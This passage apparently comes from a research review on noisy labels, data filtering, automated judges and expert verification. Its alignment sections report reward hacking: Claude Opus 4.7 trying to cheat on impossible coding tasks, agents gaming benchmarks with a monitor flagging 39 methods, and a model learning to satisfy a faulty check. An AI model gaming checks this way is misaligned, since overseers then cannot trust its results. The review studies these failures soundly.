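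Recall alone can mislead, because a verifier that reported every error in the codebook for every paper would score 100%. Measuring precision, the share of reported errors that are real, takes an expert, because a reported error that doesn't match the planted one may still be real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had experts judge the reported errors, but for an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they selected it. The 99% recall therefore has no matching precision figure.

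Single planted errors are also easier to find than real ones, because bad papers usually contain several errors, and recall fell when a paper contained more than one. Even without that drop, a verifier with an independent 90% chance of catching each error would catch all five errors in a paper only 59% of the time.

A planted error can also make a paper inconsistent. If somebody changes the sample size in one table, the text may still give the original number, and the verifier only has to notice the mismatch. But an economist who downloads the wrong dataset will carry the mistake through every table and into the conclusion, so the paper stays consistent.

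The planted errors also belong to types listed in the codebook, which isn't presented as complete. CRED therefore measures only the detection of known kinds of error, whereas a formal proof checker examines every inference, whatever the kind of mistake. Developers also can't rely on the verifiers to flag papers that need a human reviewer, because their confidence scores were too poorly calibrated.

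### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Some errors get past human reviewers as well. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it dangerous to automate alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. Their argument applies even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

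1. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them wrongly in systematic ways. One such task is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour after release.
2. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers. The errors that survive are therefore mostly ones that reviewers don't notice.
3. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, the error may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system.

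The same problem arose in reinforcement learning with a faulty check, where a model learned to produce whatever the check accepted. Here a person does the checking, and there is no answer key to reveal that person's mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a set of sound papers can support a false conclusion. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the system is safe are 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same untested assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would put the odds closer to 2 to 1. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more papers than people.

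Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses, so the dispute is over whether automation makes them worse. Their evidence on this is indirect. For example, they report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, but people caught that behaviour. Undetected errors are hard to count. They suggest studying these errors on tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, or on finished research that a model hasn't seen.

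### Safety research with a measurable result

One reply is to begin with research that can be judged without relying on a reviewer's opinion. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is especially optimistic about alignment work that experiments or formal methods can check, and suggests doing a huge amount of it to help automate the rest.

Anthropic had already used agents to search for weak-to-strong methods, and in August 2026 it tried this on a broader set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults that public benchmarks measure, including deception, flattering the user's opinions, and giving in to requests designed to evade safety training. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods for a small open model.

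Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, which is similar to the performance gap recovered. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement, so a method couldn't succeed by exploiting just one. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models.

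For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these faults contributed 30 ideas covering seven of them. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning method was the best of about 150. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities.

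In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Measurable tasks reduce the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but they still require some human or model judgement. Language models graded some of the benchmarks and all of the simulated conversations. The agents also looked for ways around the rules. A monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had retrained the same model to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 was a winning method, but the count includes only cheating that the monitor could recognise.

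The check on general abilities shows that damage can go undetected even on a task that is measured. A method failed the check only if the drop in score was too large to be chance. On a test of following instructions, the winning methods lowered the score for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten passed because, with only 200 test prompts, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to fail. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

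They also limit their conclusion to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and accept that it may not apply to the open-ended research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for delegating measurable tasks to AI so that people have more time to decide what is worth measuring. One problem frmsaul considers hard to quantify is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

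## When selecting among noisy labels beats using all of them

Many of the projects described so far discarded some of their weak labels before training, which sometimes improved the model and sometimes only shrank the dataset. Whether filtering helps depends largely on how well the filter separates right labels from wrong ones, and on what else it removes.

### What a filter has to achieve

The earlier rule for random error gives a rough test. By that rule, *n* labels with a random error rate of *e* are about as useful as *n*(1 − 2*e*)² correct labels. The table applies this to 100,000 labels, 30% of them wrong.

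| Filter | Labels kept | Share of them wrong | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 30% | 16,000 |
| Keeps 80% of right labels, 20% of wrong ones | 62,000 | 10% | 40,300 |
| Keeps 60% of right labels, 40% of wrong ones | 54,000 | 22% | 16,700 |
| Keeps half at random | 50,000 | 30% | 8,000 |

The first filter more than doubles the value of the dataset, although it discards 14,000 correct labels. The second barely helps. A filter that kept 59% of the correct labels and 41% of the incorrect ones would not increase the dataset's value, so a rule can be clearly better than chance at spotting errors and still not be worth using.

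A theorem from 2022 supports the formula. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), who later developed the neighbourhood theory of weak-to-strong generalization, studied labels that come from simple rules. For two equally common classes, they showed that noisy labels raise a model's error by at most about

1/(1 − *a* − *b*) × √(complexity of the model / *n*)

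where *a* is the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and *b* is the share of "no" labels that are wrong. If both equal *e*, the labels affect the bound only through *n*(1 − 2*e*)².

The proof assumes that, among examples with the same correct label, labelling errors are independent of the model's input. In the paper's motivating case, chest X-rays, rules assign labels from the written report, and the model receives only the image. The assumption is doubtful even there, because radiologists often leave an enlarged heart out of reports on intensive-care patients, and a model may be able to recognise those patients' images.

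### Choosing labels by their neighbours

The filter that Lang and colleagues used, called the cut statistic, looks for labels that disagree with the labels of similar examples.

1. Use a pretrained model to find each example's 20 nearest neighbours.
2. Add up the neighbours that have a different label, giving closer ones more weight.
3. Subtract the total expected if labels were random, and divide by the standard deviation.
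4. Keep the examples with the lowest scores.

Suppose half the reviews in a set are labelled "positive". A positive review with 20 equally close neighbours should disagree with ten by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If it disagrees with only three, its score is (3 − 10)/2.2, or about −3.1, and the filter will probably keep it.

Lang and colleagues made 70 comparisons, covering seven text datasets, five ways of combining the rules and two models. The filter improved accuracy in 61 of them, and the average gain over all 70 was 3.65 percentage points. These figures slightly overstate the filter's benefit, because the researchers used correct labels to decide what fraction to keep. Keeping everything was one of the options, so the filter could do worse only when those labels led to a poor choice. Still, 100 correct labels were enough to get a broadly similar benefit.

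The choice of pretrained model matters in specialist fields. On biomedical abstracts, the F1 score was 58.2 with no filter, 59.6 when a general language model found the neighbours, and 61.1 when a biomedical one did. Lang and colleagues also tried giving suspicious examples their neighbours' majority label instead of discarding them, but this mostly failed. Near the boundary between two classes, most of the neighbours may be mislabelled too.

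### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table is optimistic because it treats all errors as random. Suppose 10,000 of the 30,000 wrong labels are mistakes that every labeller makes, so an agreement filter keeps them all. If the filter also keeps 80% of the right labels and 20% of the other wrong ones, the overall error rate falls from 30% to 20%, but the proportion of labels with a shared mistake rises from 10% to 14%.

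Filters also remove rare and difficult cases, on which labellers tend to disagree. Suppose 5,000 of the labels concern a rare type of example, and the filter keeps only 30% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. By the same formula, those labels are worth 800 correct labels before filtering and about 420 afterwards, even if filtering makes the whole dataset more valuable. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) warns that its own method for detecting noise, if used alone as a filter, could remove valid examples, including some from underrepresented groups.

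Training on the cleanest subset can therefore produce a less accurate model. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compared three filters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after corrupting some of the labels. About 0.05% of the labels kept by the strictest filter were wrong, and the model trained on them reached 77.4% accuracy. About 7% of the labels kept by another filter were wrong, but its model reached 81.9%. The strictest filter kept the examples that were easiest for a model to fit. These are mostly labeled correctly, but a model probably has little left to learn from them.

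### Discarding, weighting and repairing

Discarding a label is the same as giving it zero weight in training. If a developer knows how reliable each group of labels is, the best weighting can't do worse than discarding, because a weight of zero is one of the options.

The filter that keeps 60% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones rejects 46,000 labels. Of these, 39% are wrong, so together they are still worth about 2,200 correct labels. The best weights are proportional to 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the error rate, which gives each rejected label about two-fifths of the weight of a kept one. With these weights, the whole dataset is worth 18,800 correct labels, compared with 16,700 after discarding the rejected labels and 16,000 with equal weights. Beating a model trained on all the labels with equal weights is therefore a weak test of a filter.

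Developers have to estimate the reliabilities, and a bad estimate can make weighting worse than discarding. But the estimates may not need to be very good. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 25% to 39% of the answers that a checker accepted were right, yet its verdicts still helped when the researchers used them as weights in a vote. Developers can also discard a suspicious label but keep the example. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, DivideMix did this and reached 83.7%, more than any of the three filters, in the same training time.

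A developer can also repair labels, if there is a way to catch bad repairs. Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson (2025), in *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, propose changing the data in batches. A person checks a random sample of each batch and accepts the whole batch only if enough of the sample is right. A batch of 1,000 changes that is 60% right still helps, because it removes 600 errors and adds 400. They prove that repeating this eventually removes every error if good batches turn up often enough and the acceptance threshold is strict enough. The proof also covers a checker who sometimes approves bad changes, but only if those mistakes are random.

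### Hard examples and wrong labels

Some filters select for correctness and others for difficulty, and a filter for difficulty can end up selecting mislabelled examples. Such filters often treat an example as difficult if the model keeps getting it wrong, but this also happens when the label is wrong. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) replaced 20% of the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Methods that favoured examples with a high loss then repeatedly picked the mislabelled ones.

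Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) analyse both kinds of filter in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*. Their examples are random points in a space with many dimensions, and the correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary a point lies. The labeller uses its own boundary, at an angle to the true one, and the selector uses a third. How selection works then depends on how accurate the labeller and selector are and how closely their boundaries match.

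A point is "hard" if it lies near the selector's boundary and "easy" if it lies far away. One kind of rule selects points by difficulty alone, while the other also requires the label to match the one the selector would have given.

Suppose the labeller's boundary is 18 degrees off. The labeller then mislabels every point between its boundary and the true one, which is 18/180, or 10%, of all points. These errors are systematic, so a model trained on unlimited labels from this source is still wrong 10% of the time.

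A selector that knows the true boundary can lower the model's error by choosing points by difficulty alone. Most mislabelled points lie near that boundary, so about 20% of the harder half have wrong labels, compared with 0.3% of the easier half. With unlimited data, the paper's formulas give a model error of 0.7% after training on the easier half, 8.5% on the harder half, and 10% on everything. But if the selector has the same boundary as the labeller, the error stays at 10% whichever half it keeps.

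The main theorem generalises part of this. It assumes an excellent selector and compares rules that keep the same fraction of a very large dataset. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the labeller is also excellent, because points near the boundary locate it most precisely, but keeping the easiest examples is best if the labeller is poor.

The assumption about the selector is strong. For a yes-or-no label, a selector that reliably detects wrong labels also reveals the right ones, so the developer hardly needs the labeller. The assumption is more plausible for proofs or programs, where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

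Dohmatob and colleagues also simulated four situations, combining a good or poor labeller with a small or large dataset, and varied how many of the hardest examples they kept. Keeping everything was best in three of the four. Keeping a small, hard subset was best when the labeller was good and the dataset was large. In the cases with a poor labeller, though, the selector was no more accurate than the labeller, and the simulation didn't include keeping easy examples, so it doesn't show that a poor labeller always calls for more data.

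The predicted switch appeared in an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. One model supplied both the labels and the difficulty scores. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had learned from 160,000 photographs, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from all 1.2 million. The researchers also retrained a model repeatedly on its own labels. Accuracy fell with each round when they used every label, but held steady when they kept only hard examples that had also passed a check for validity.

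### A thousand examples against a million

Dohmatob and colleagues apply their theory to two results on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Averaged across all questions, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for one trained on the full set of 59,000. On the hardest questions, a model trained on a million examples scored 64.9%, compared with 28.4% for one trained on 1,000. They argue that the model was already strong on most questions, so a few hard examples were enough to refine it, but that it was weak on the hardest questions and needed more data there.

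The contrast is much less striking in the original papers. The first result comes from *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), and the 56.7% includes the effect of a technique that made the model generate longer reasoning during the test. Without it, the selected examples gave 50.0% and the full set gave 53.3%, a difference of one question in a 30-question competition. A random 1,000 examples gave 36.7%. Selection therefore did much better than random sampling and cut training from 394 GPU-hours to 7, but there is no sign that it beat training on the full set.

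The selection also had little to do with correctness. Muennighoff and colleagues removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two existing models could answer, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring long solutions. Only 53.6% of the solutions they kept were correct. Training on them still worked, probably because the model could already reason and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length.

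The second result comes from *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which reports 64.6% rather than 64.9%. That result covers just 12 questions, and another team trained the model that used a million examples. "Less is more" didn't hold for the average over all 30 questions either, which rose from 55.7% with 1,000 examples to 71.7% with a million. On the four most difficult questions, the models trained only on worked solutions scored about zero however much data they had.

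Sun and colleagues also tested selection directly by picking about 1,000 examples that closely resembled the hard test questions, an advantage no developer would normally have. These examples gave 33.6% on those questions, compared with 28.4% for a random 1,000. Doubling the random set to 2,000 helped more, by at least seven points.

The researchers suggest that these results arise because hard questions need many steps, each of which can fail. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 35% of the time. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it solves the problem 74% of the time. More examples may make each step more reliable. A poor labeller is an unlikely explanation, because a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions in the researchers' own training sets, and they removed those with wrong answers.

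### Better models and faster training

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at JD.com and Oxford, distinguishes two benefits of selecting data. Selection gives "acceleration" if the model reaches the same accuracy with fewer examples, which saves computation. It gives "advancement" if the model ends up better than it could have been with any amount of unselected data.

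Selecting among noisy labels can beat using all of them only if the training data differ from the target, the task the developer cares about, and the selection rule can reduce that difference. If there is no difference, a model trained on enough of the data already minimises the loss on the target, and no subset can lower it further.

Systematic label error creates an accuracy gap between filtered and unfiltered labels that more labels can't close. Random error mostly doesn't, because it averages out. The gain from 16,000 to 40,300 in the first table is therefore a gain in speed, and anyone who can keep buying cheap labels will eventually get the same accuracy without a filter.

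Wang and colleagues tested the distinction by training a language model with 1.1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages. Each selection method kept three billion tokens from a pool of five billion. The target was more of the same web text in one version and a collection of worked mathematics problems in the other. The table gives average accuracy on the same eight tests for both versions.

| Training data | Target: web text | Target: worked problems |
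|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Random selection | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| RHO-1, which uses a sample of the target | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| BLADE, which uses a sample of the target | 17.5% | 31.3% |

Three methods that ignored the target scored between 14.3% and 14.9%, worse than choosing at random. The eight tests are mostly mathematics problems, so accuracy on them doesn't directly measure success on web text. But the loss on unseen web text was also lowest when the model trained on everything.

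A second experiment, which varied the proportions of different kinds of text, showed acceleration more directly. Partway through training, one method was well ahead of using equal proportions, but its lead had disappeared by the end.

Wang and colleagues offer a way to check whether the training data differs from the target before running selection. They train a model once on all the data and subtract its loss on the training data from its loss on the target. Because some text is harder to predict than other text, they then subtract the same difference for a reference model that never saw the training data. If the trained model's loss is 2.4 on the target and 2.0 on the training data, and the reference model's losses are 2.6 and 2.5, the result is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. In the experiment above, the result was 0.016 for web text and 0.158 for worked problems, and BLADE's advantage grew steadily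 as the researchers shifted the target from web text to worked problems. A result near zero doesn't prove that there is no difference, because two datasets can differ and still have similar losses.

The language-model experiments used data that differed in subject matter and had no deliberately wrong labels. The evidence that selection can correct systematic label error comes from the paper's simplified model, where the selector has access to which labels conflict with the target. A laboratory would have to get that information from experts or experiments.

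### How the length of training changes the best filter

A strict filter leaves fewer examples, so the model sees each one more often and learns less from each repeat. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) measured this with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose image and caption matched best. When the model saw 128 million pairs in training, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, when a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair some 35 times, training on the unfiltered data was better.

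The best cut-off moved in the same way. With the shortest training, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. When training ran 20 times as long, the order reversed. A cut-off chosen in a short trial run may therefore be too strict for the final model, particularly in a field where the dataset is small and training passes over it many times.

### Conditions for selection to help

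- The filter must be good at separating right labels from wrong ones. At a 30% error rate, keeping 60% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones is barely worth the trouble.
- Its mistakes must differ from the labellers' mistakes. In the model that Dohmatob and colleagues analyse, a selector with the labeller's own boundary achieves nothing. The agreement filter in mathematics combined two methods that often fail for different reasons, while the gene-perturbation filter relied on six closely related labellers and showed no clear advantage over the full dataset.
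- For a gain that more data wouldn't erase, the filter has to correct a difference between the training data and the target, as in the experiment with worked problems.
- A preference for hard examples makes sense only when the labels are accurate. The theorem and the ImageNet experiment both favour easy examples when the labeller is poor.
- Enough varied data must remain for the planned length of training, as the image-caption results show. AlphaFold 2's confidence rule limited the loss by discarding only parts of predicted structures.
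- Somebody has to set the cut-off using labels they trust. Lang and colleagues managed with 100.

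## How much expert checking is still needed to measure reliability

A hundred trusted labels may be enough to choose a filter, but they give only a rough measure of the finished model. If experts check 100 random answers and find 80 right, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many labels. An automatic judge, usually a language model that marks answers right or wrong, can mark 10,000 answers at little cost. This gives a very narrow interval, but it may be centred on the wrong accuracy.

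### Correcting an automatic judge

Prediction-powered inference uses a few expert labels to estimate the average error of many automatic ones, then subtracts it. For an average, such as a model's accuracy, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for *N* examples with automatic labels only and *n* examples with both kinds:

estimate = average automatic label over the *N* examples − average of (automatic label − expert label) over the *n* examples

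The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / *n* + variance of the automatic labels / *N*)

Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and accepts 82% of them. Experts and the judge both mark another 400 randomly chosen answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert finds the answer right | 300 | 8 |
| Expert finds the answer wrong | 36 | 56 |

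On the 400 answers that experts labelled, the judge accepts 84% and the experts accept 77%, so the judge's rate is seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from the judge's uncorrected estimate of 82% gives 75%, give or take 3.3 points. The expert labels alone would give 77%, give or take 4.1, and it would take about 640 of them to reach the same precision, so the judge saves about 240 expert labels. The uncorrected estimate, with a margin of only 0.8 points, looks far more precise but is probably wrong.

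The method also works for medians and regression coefficients, and it requires no assumptions about how the judge works. With a poor judge, the original version can give a wider confidence interval than the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting to the quality of the automatic labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for how many expert labels a study needs, and warns that counting predictions as expert labels makes a study too small.

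In the basic version, experts must check a random sample of the cases the developer cares about, and the judge must not have been trained on those examples. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that training on them would make the judge's errors look smaller than they are and the interval too narrow. A laboratory using this version therefore can't train its judge on 400 expert labels and then use the same 400 to correct it.

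Some developers instead try to remove a specific bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, but this can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines one collection of machine-written summaries in which people also gave longer summaries higher scores, with a correlation of 0.79. Correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. Human scores were needed to tell whether length was a bias or a sign of quality.

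### The factor-of-two limit

Unlimited automatic labels can't replace the expert ones, because the experts still have to measure the judge's error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example above, *ρ*² is about 0.45, so the best possible saving is a factor of 1.8. They also proved that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test. The judge can then at best halve the number of expert labels.

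Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge misgrades 100 of the 1,000. The judge is most useful if it flags all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all false alarms. Every answer it accepts is then right, and half of the 200 it flags are wrong. The variance of a yes-or-no result with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for an answer picked at random from the whole set. Within the two groups, it is 0.25 for the flagged fifth and zero for the rest, an average of 0.05. For the same precision, the experts therefore need 0.05/0.09, or 56%, as many labels as they would without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, they need 80% as many.

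The limit depends on several assumptions.

- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to twenty.
- Experts label a uniform random sample. Sampling separately from different types of question can help, but in the paper's experiments with leading models, adding a judge to such a sample rarely saved more than a factor of two either.
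- The estimate has to be unbiased, and the method treats the judge as a black box.
- Verdicts are yes or no. For judges that give a probability, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no verdicts from AI models reduced the number of expert labels needed by less than half, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Earlier studies had rarely found a benefit greater than that of adding 50% more expert labels. The factor-of-two limit also applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the model being evaluated. It doesn't apply where checking is much easier than answering, as with formal proofs.

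An uncorrected judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on all of those and another 5%, for a true accuracy of 85%, while model B is right on all of those and another 15%, for 95%. Scored against the judge's answers, A gets 95% and B gets 85%, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model. Dorner and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B, which is right on 79% of the exam questions, put the ten best models badly out of order when used as a judge.

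### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can supply the full label. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama assume that each of a question's *K* options belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one option at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is the answer. A "yes" gives a full label, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out only that option.

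The earlier calculation for four options extends to any number. Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *q* the share of its answers that avoid the ruled-out option. A wrong answer matches that option with probability 1/(*K* − 1), so *q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). Rearranging gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

The formula multiplies any chance error in *q* by *K* − 1. The variance of the estimate is (*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n* with *n* complementary labels, compared with *A*(1 − *A*)/*n* with *n* full ones. Dividing one by the other gives the number of complementary labels that are worth one full label:

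1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*

With four options and 80% accuracy, it takes 3.5 complementary labels, each ruling out one option, to match one full label. A quarter of the randomly picked options are the right answer, and those give full labels. Asking 400 specialists one question each would therefore give about 100 full labels and 300 complementary ones, together worth about 186 full labels. These short questions save money if each costs less than about 46% of a full label.

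The method is much less efficient with many options and a weak model. Yin and colleagues tested it on sorting medical abstracts by type of disease and Japanese financial reports by industry. For every full label, they used *K* − 1 complementary ones. The table shows a language model's estimated accuracy and the standard deviation of each estimate.

| Task | Full labels | Complementary labels | Both combined |
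|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| 496 financial reports | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |

The financial task has 16 industries, and the model was right only about a fifth of the time. Under those conditions, it takes about 71 complementary labels, which each rule out one industry, to measure accuracy as precisely as one full label does. There were only 15 complementary labels for each full label, so they added little.

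Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as a training signal. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, search for good ways to organise a group of language-model agents, and normally need correct answers to score each design. Using complementary labels instead, they found designs that outperformed manual ones on GPQA, mathematics and the medical abstracts. The researchers ran each search with *q* and with the converted accuracy and reported whichever did better, which slightly inflates the result. The comparison with manual designs also doesn't show how much better the search would have done with full labels.

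No specialist took part in any of these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels from the answer keys, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists would sometimes reject the right answer, and the formula magnifies such mistakes. Suppose a specialist fails to recognise the right answer 16% of the time when it belongs to her field. About 5% of the options ruled out will be correct, and a model with 80% accuracy will appear to have 69%. If 5% of full labels were wrong, the measured accuracy would fall by only about four points. With 16 options, the same 5% of false rejections would lower the estimate by 59 points.

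A failure rate of 16% isn't pessimistic, given that GPQA's specialists missed about a third of the questions in their own subjects. Judging that a disease is unrelated to the heart may be easier than answering a GPQA question, but nobody seems to have measured how often specialists get it wrong. A developer could measure this by testing specialists on questions with known answers, but that again requires full labels.

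### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Full labels from experts contain errors too, as the BIRD queries and the retina specialists' missed cases showed. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists, is a well-documented example in science. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that may not be a gas and of which laboratories have made only a few atoms.

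The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. The selection rule made this worse. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page by one of the test's makers, says that a question reached human review only if leading models failed it. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter. A model will nearly always "fail" a question with a wrong answer key, even if it answers correctly. If just 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of them passed, they would make up 27% of the questions sent to reviewers.

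*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports less error than FutureHouse found. In the exam makers' own checks, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must reject another expert's answer before it counts as wrong.

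Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) later checked the whole test in *HLE-Verified*, combining reviews by specialists with repeated attempts by several AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. For the repairs, two teams of experts proposed corrections independently and a third group decided between them. The researchers couldn't settle the remaining 689 questions. Repairs include fixes to unclear wording and faulty explanations, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

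Part of that rise could come from the checking method. The reviewers looked for questions on which the models and the answer key disagreed, so they were less likely to notice a wrong key when the models gave the same wrong answer. The pathologists who re-read only a model's apparent errors introduced a similar bias in the model's favour.

The test's makers now maintain a corrected version too, HLE-Rolling, last updated in September 2026. Scale Labs says it is intended for use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which wrong answer keys prevent higher scores. The makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in a model's score between versions doesn't come from the corrections alone.

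Errors of this size mattered little when the best models scored below 10%, but they matter more as models improve. If 15% of the answer keys are wrong and a model never matches them, a score of 70% means it got 82% of the questions with correct keys right. Prediction-powered inference can't fix this, because it adjusts the judge's scores towards the experts' labels, including the wrong ones.

### Checkers who have seen the AI's answer

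An expert's label is also less useful if the AI has influenced it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments with people who knew little or nothing about the subjects. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below what they would have achieved by always accepting the model's initial answer. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both sides weren't significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on questions that the model got wrong.

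The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers, each earning at least $840, checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Their accuracy averaged 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, compared with 75% for GPT-4's own answers. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of GPT-4's claims made people trust its conclusion more.

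Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though two others scored only 50% and 58%. With just ten people, these results are only suggestive.

These results conflict with the 2022 experiments in which people working with an unreliable model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The gains may have come largely from people answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy wouldn't work for checking a model that knows more than its checkers.

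Specialists may resist this influence better than freelancers, but the paper cites a study that observed confirmation bias in pathology work that involved AI. Even a modest effect would distort prediction-powered inference. Suppose the experts in the earlier example saw the judge's verdicts first and adopted half of its mistakes. The judge's measured bias would fall from 7 points to 3.5, and the estimate would rise from 75% to 78.5%. The margin of error would also shrink, from 3.3 points to 2.4, because the experts and the judge would disagree less often. The interval would no longer include 75%. Experts should therefore label test examples before they see the judge's verdict and, where the task allows, before they see the model's answer.

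### What an expert budget buys

The next table shows how many labels it takes to measure an accuracy of about 80% with 95% confidence. The third column assumes that using a judge helps as much as having 50% more expert labels, which is near the top of what most earlier studies found. The last column is for four-option questions.

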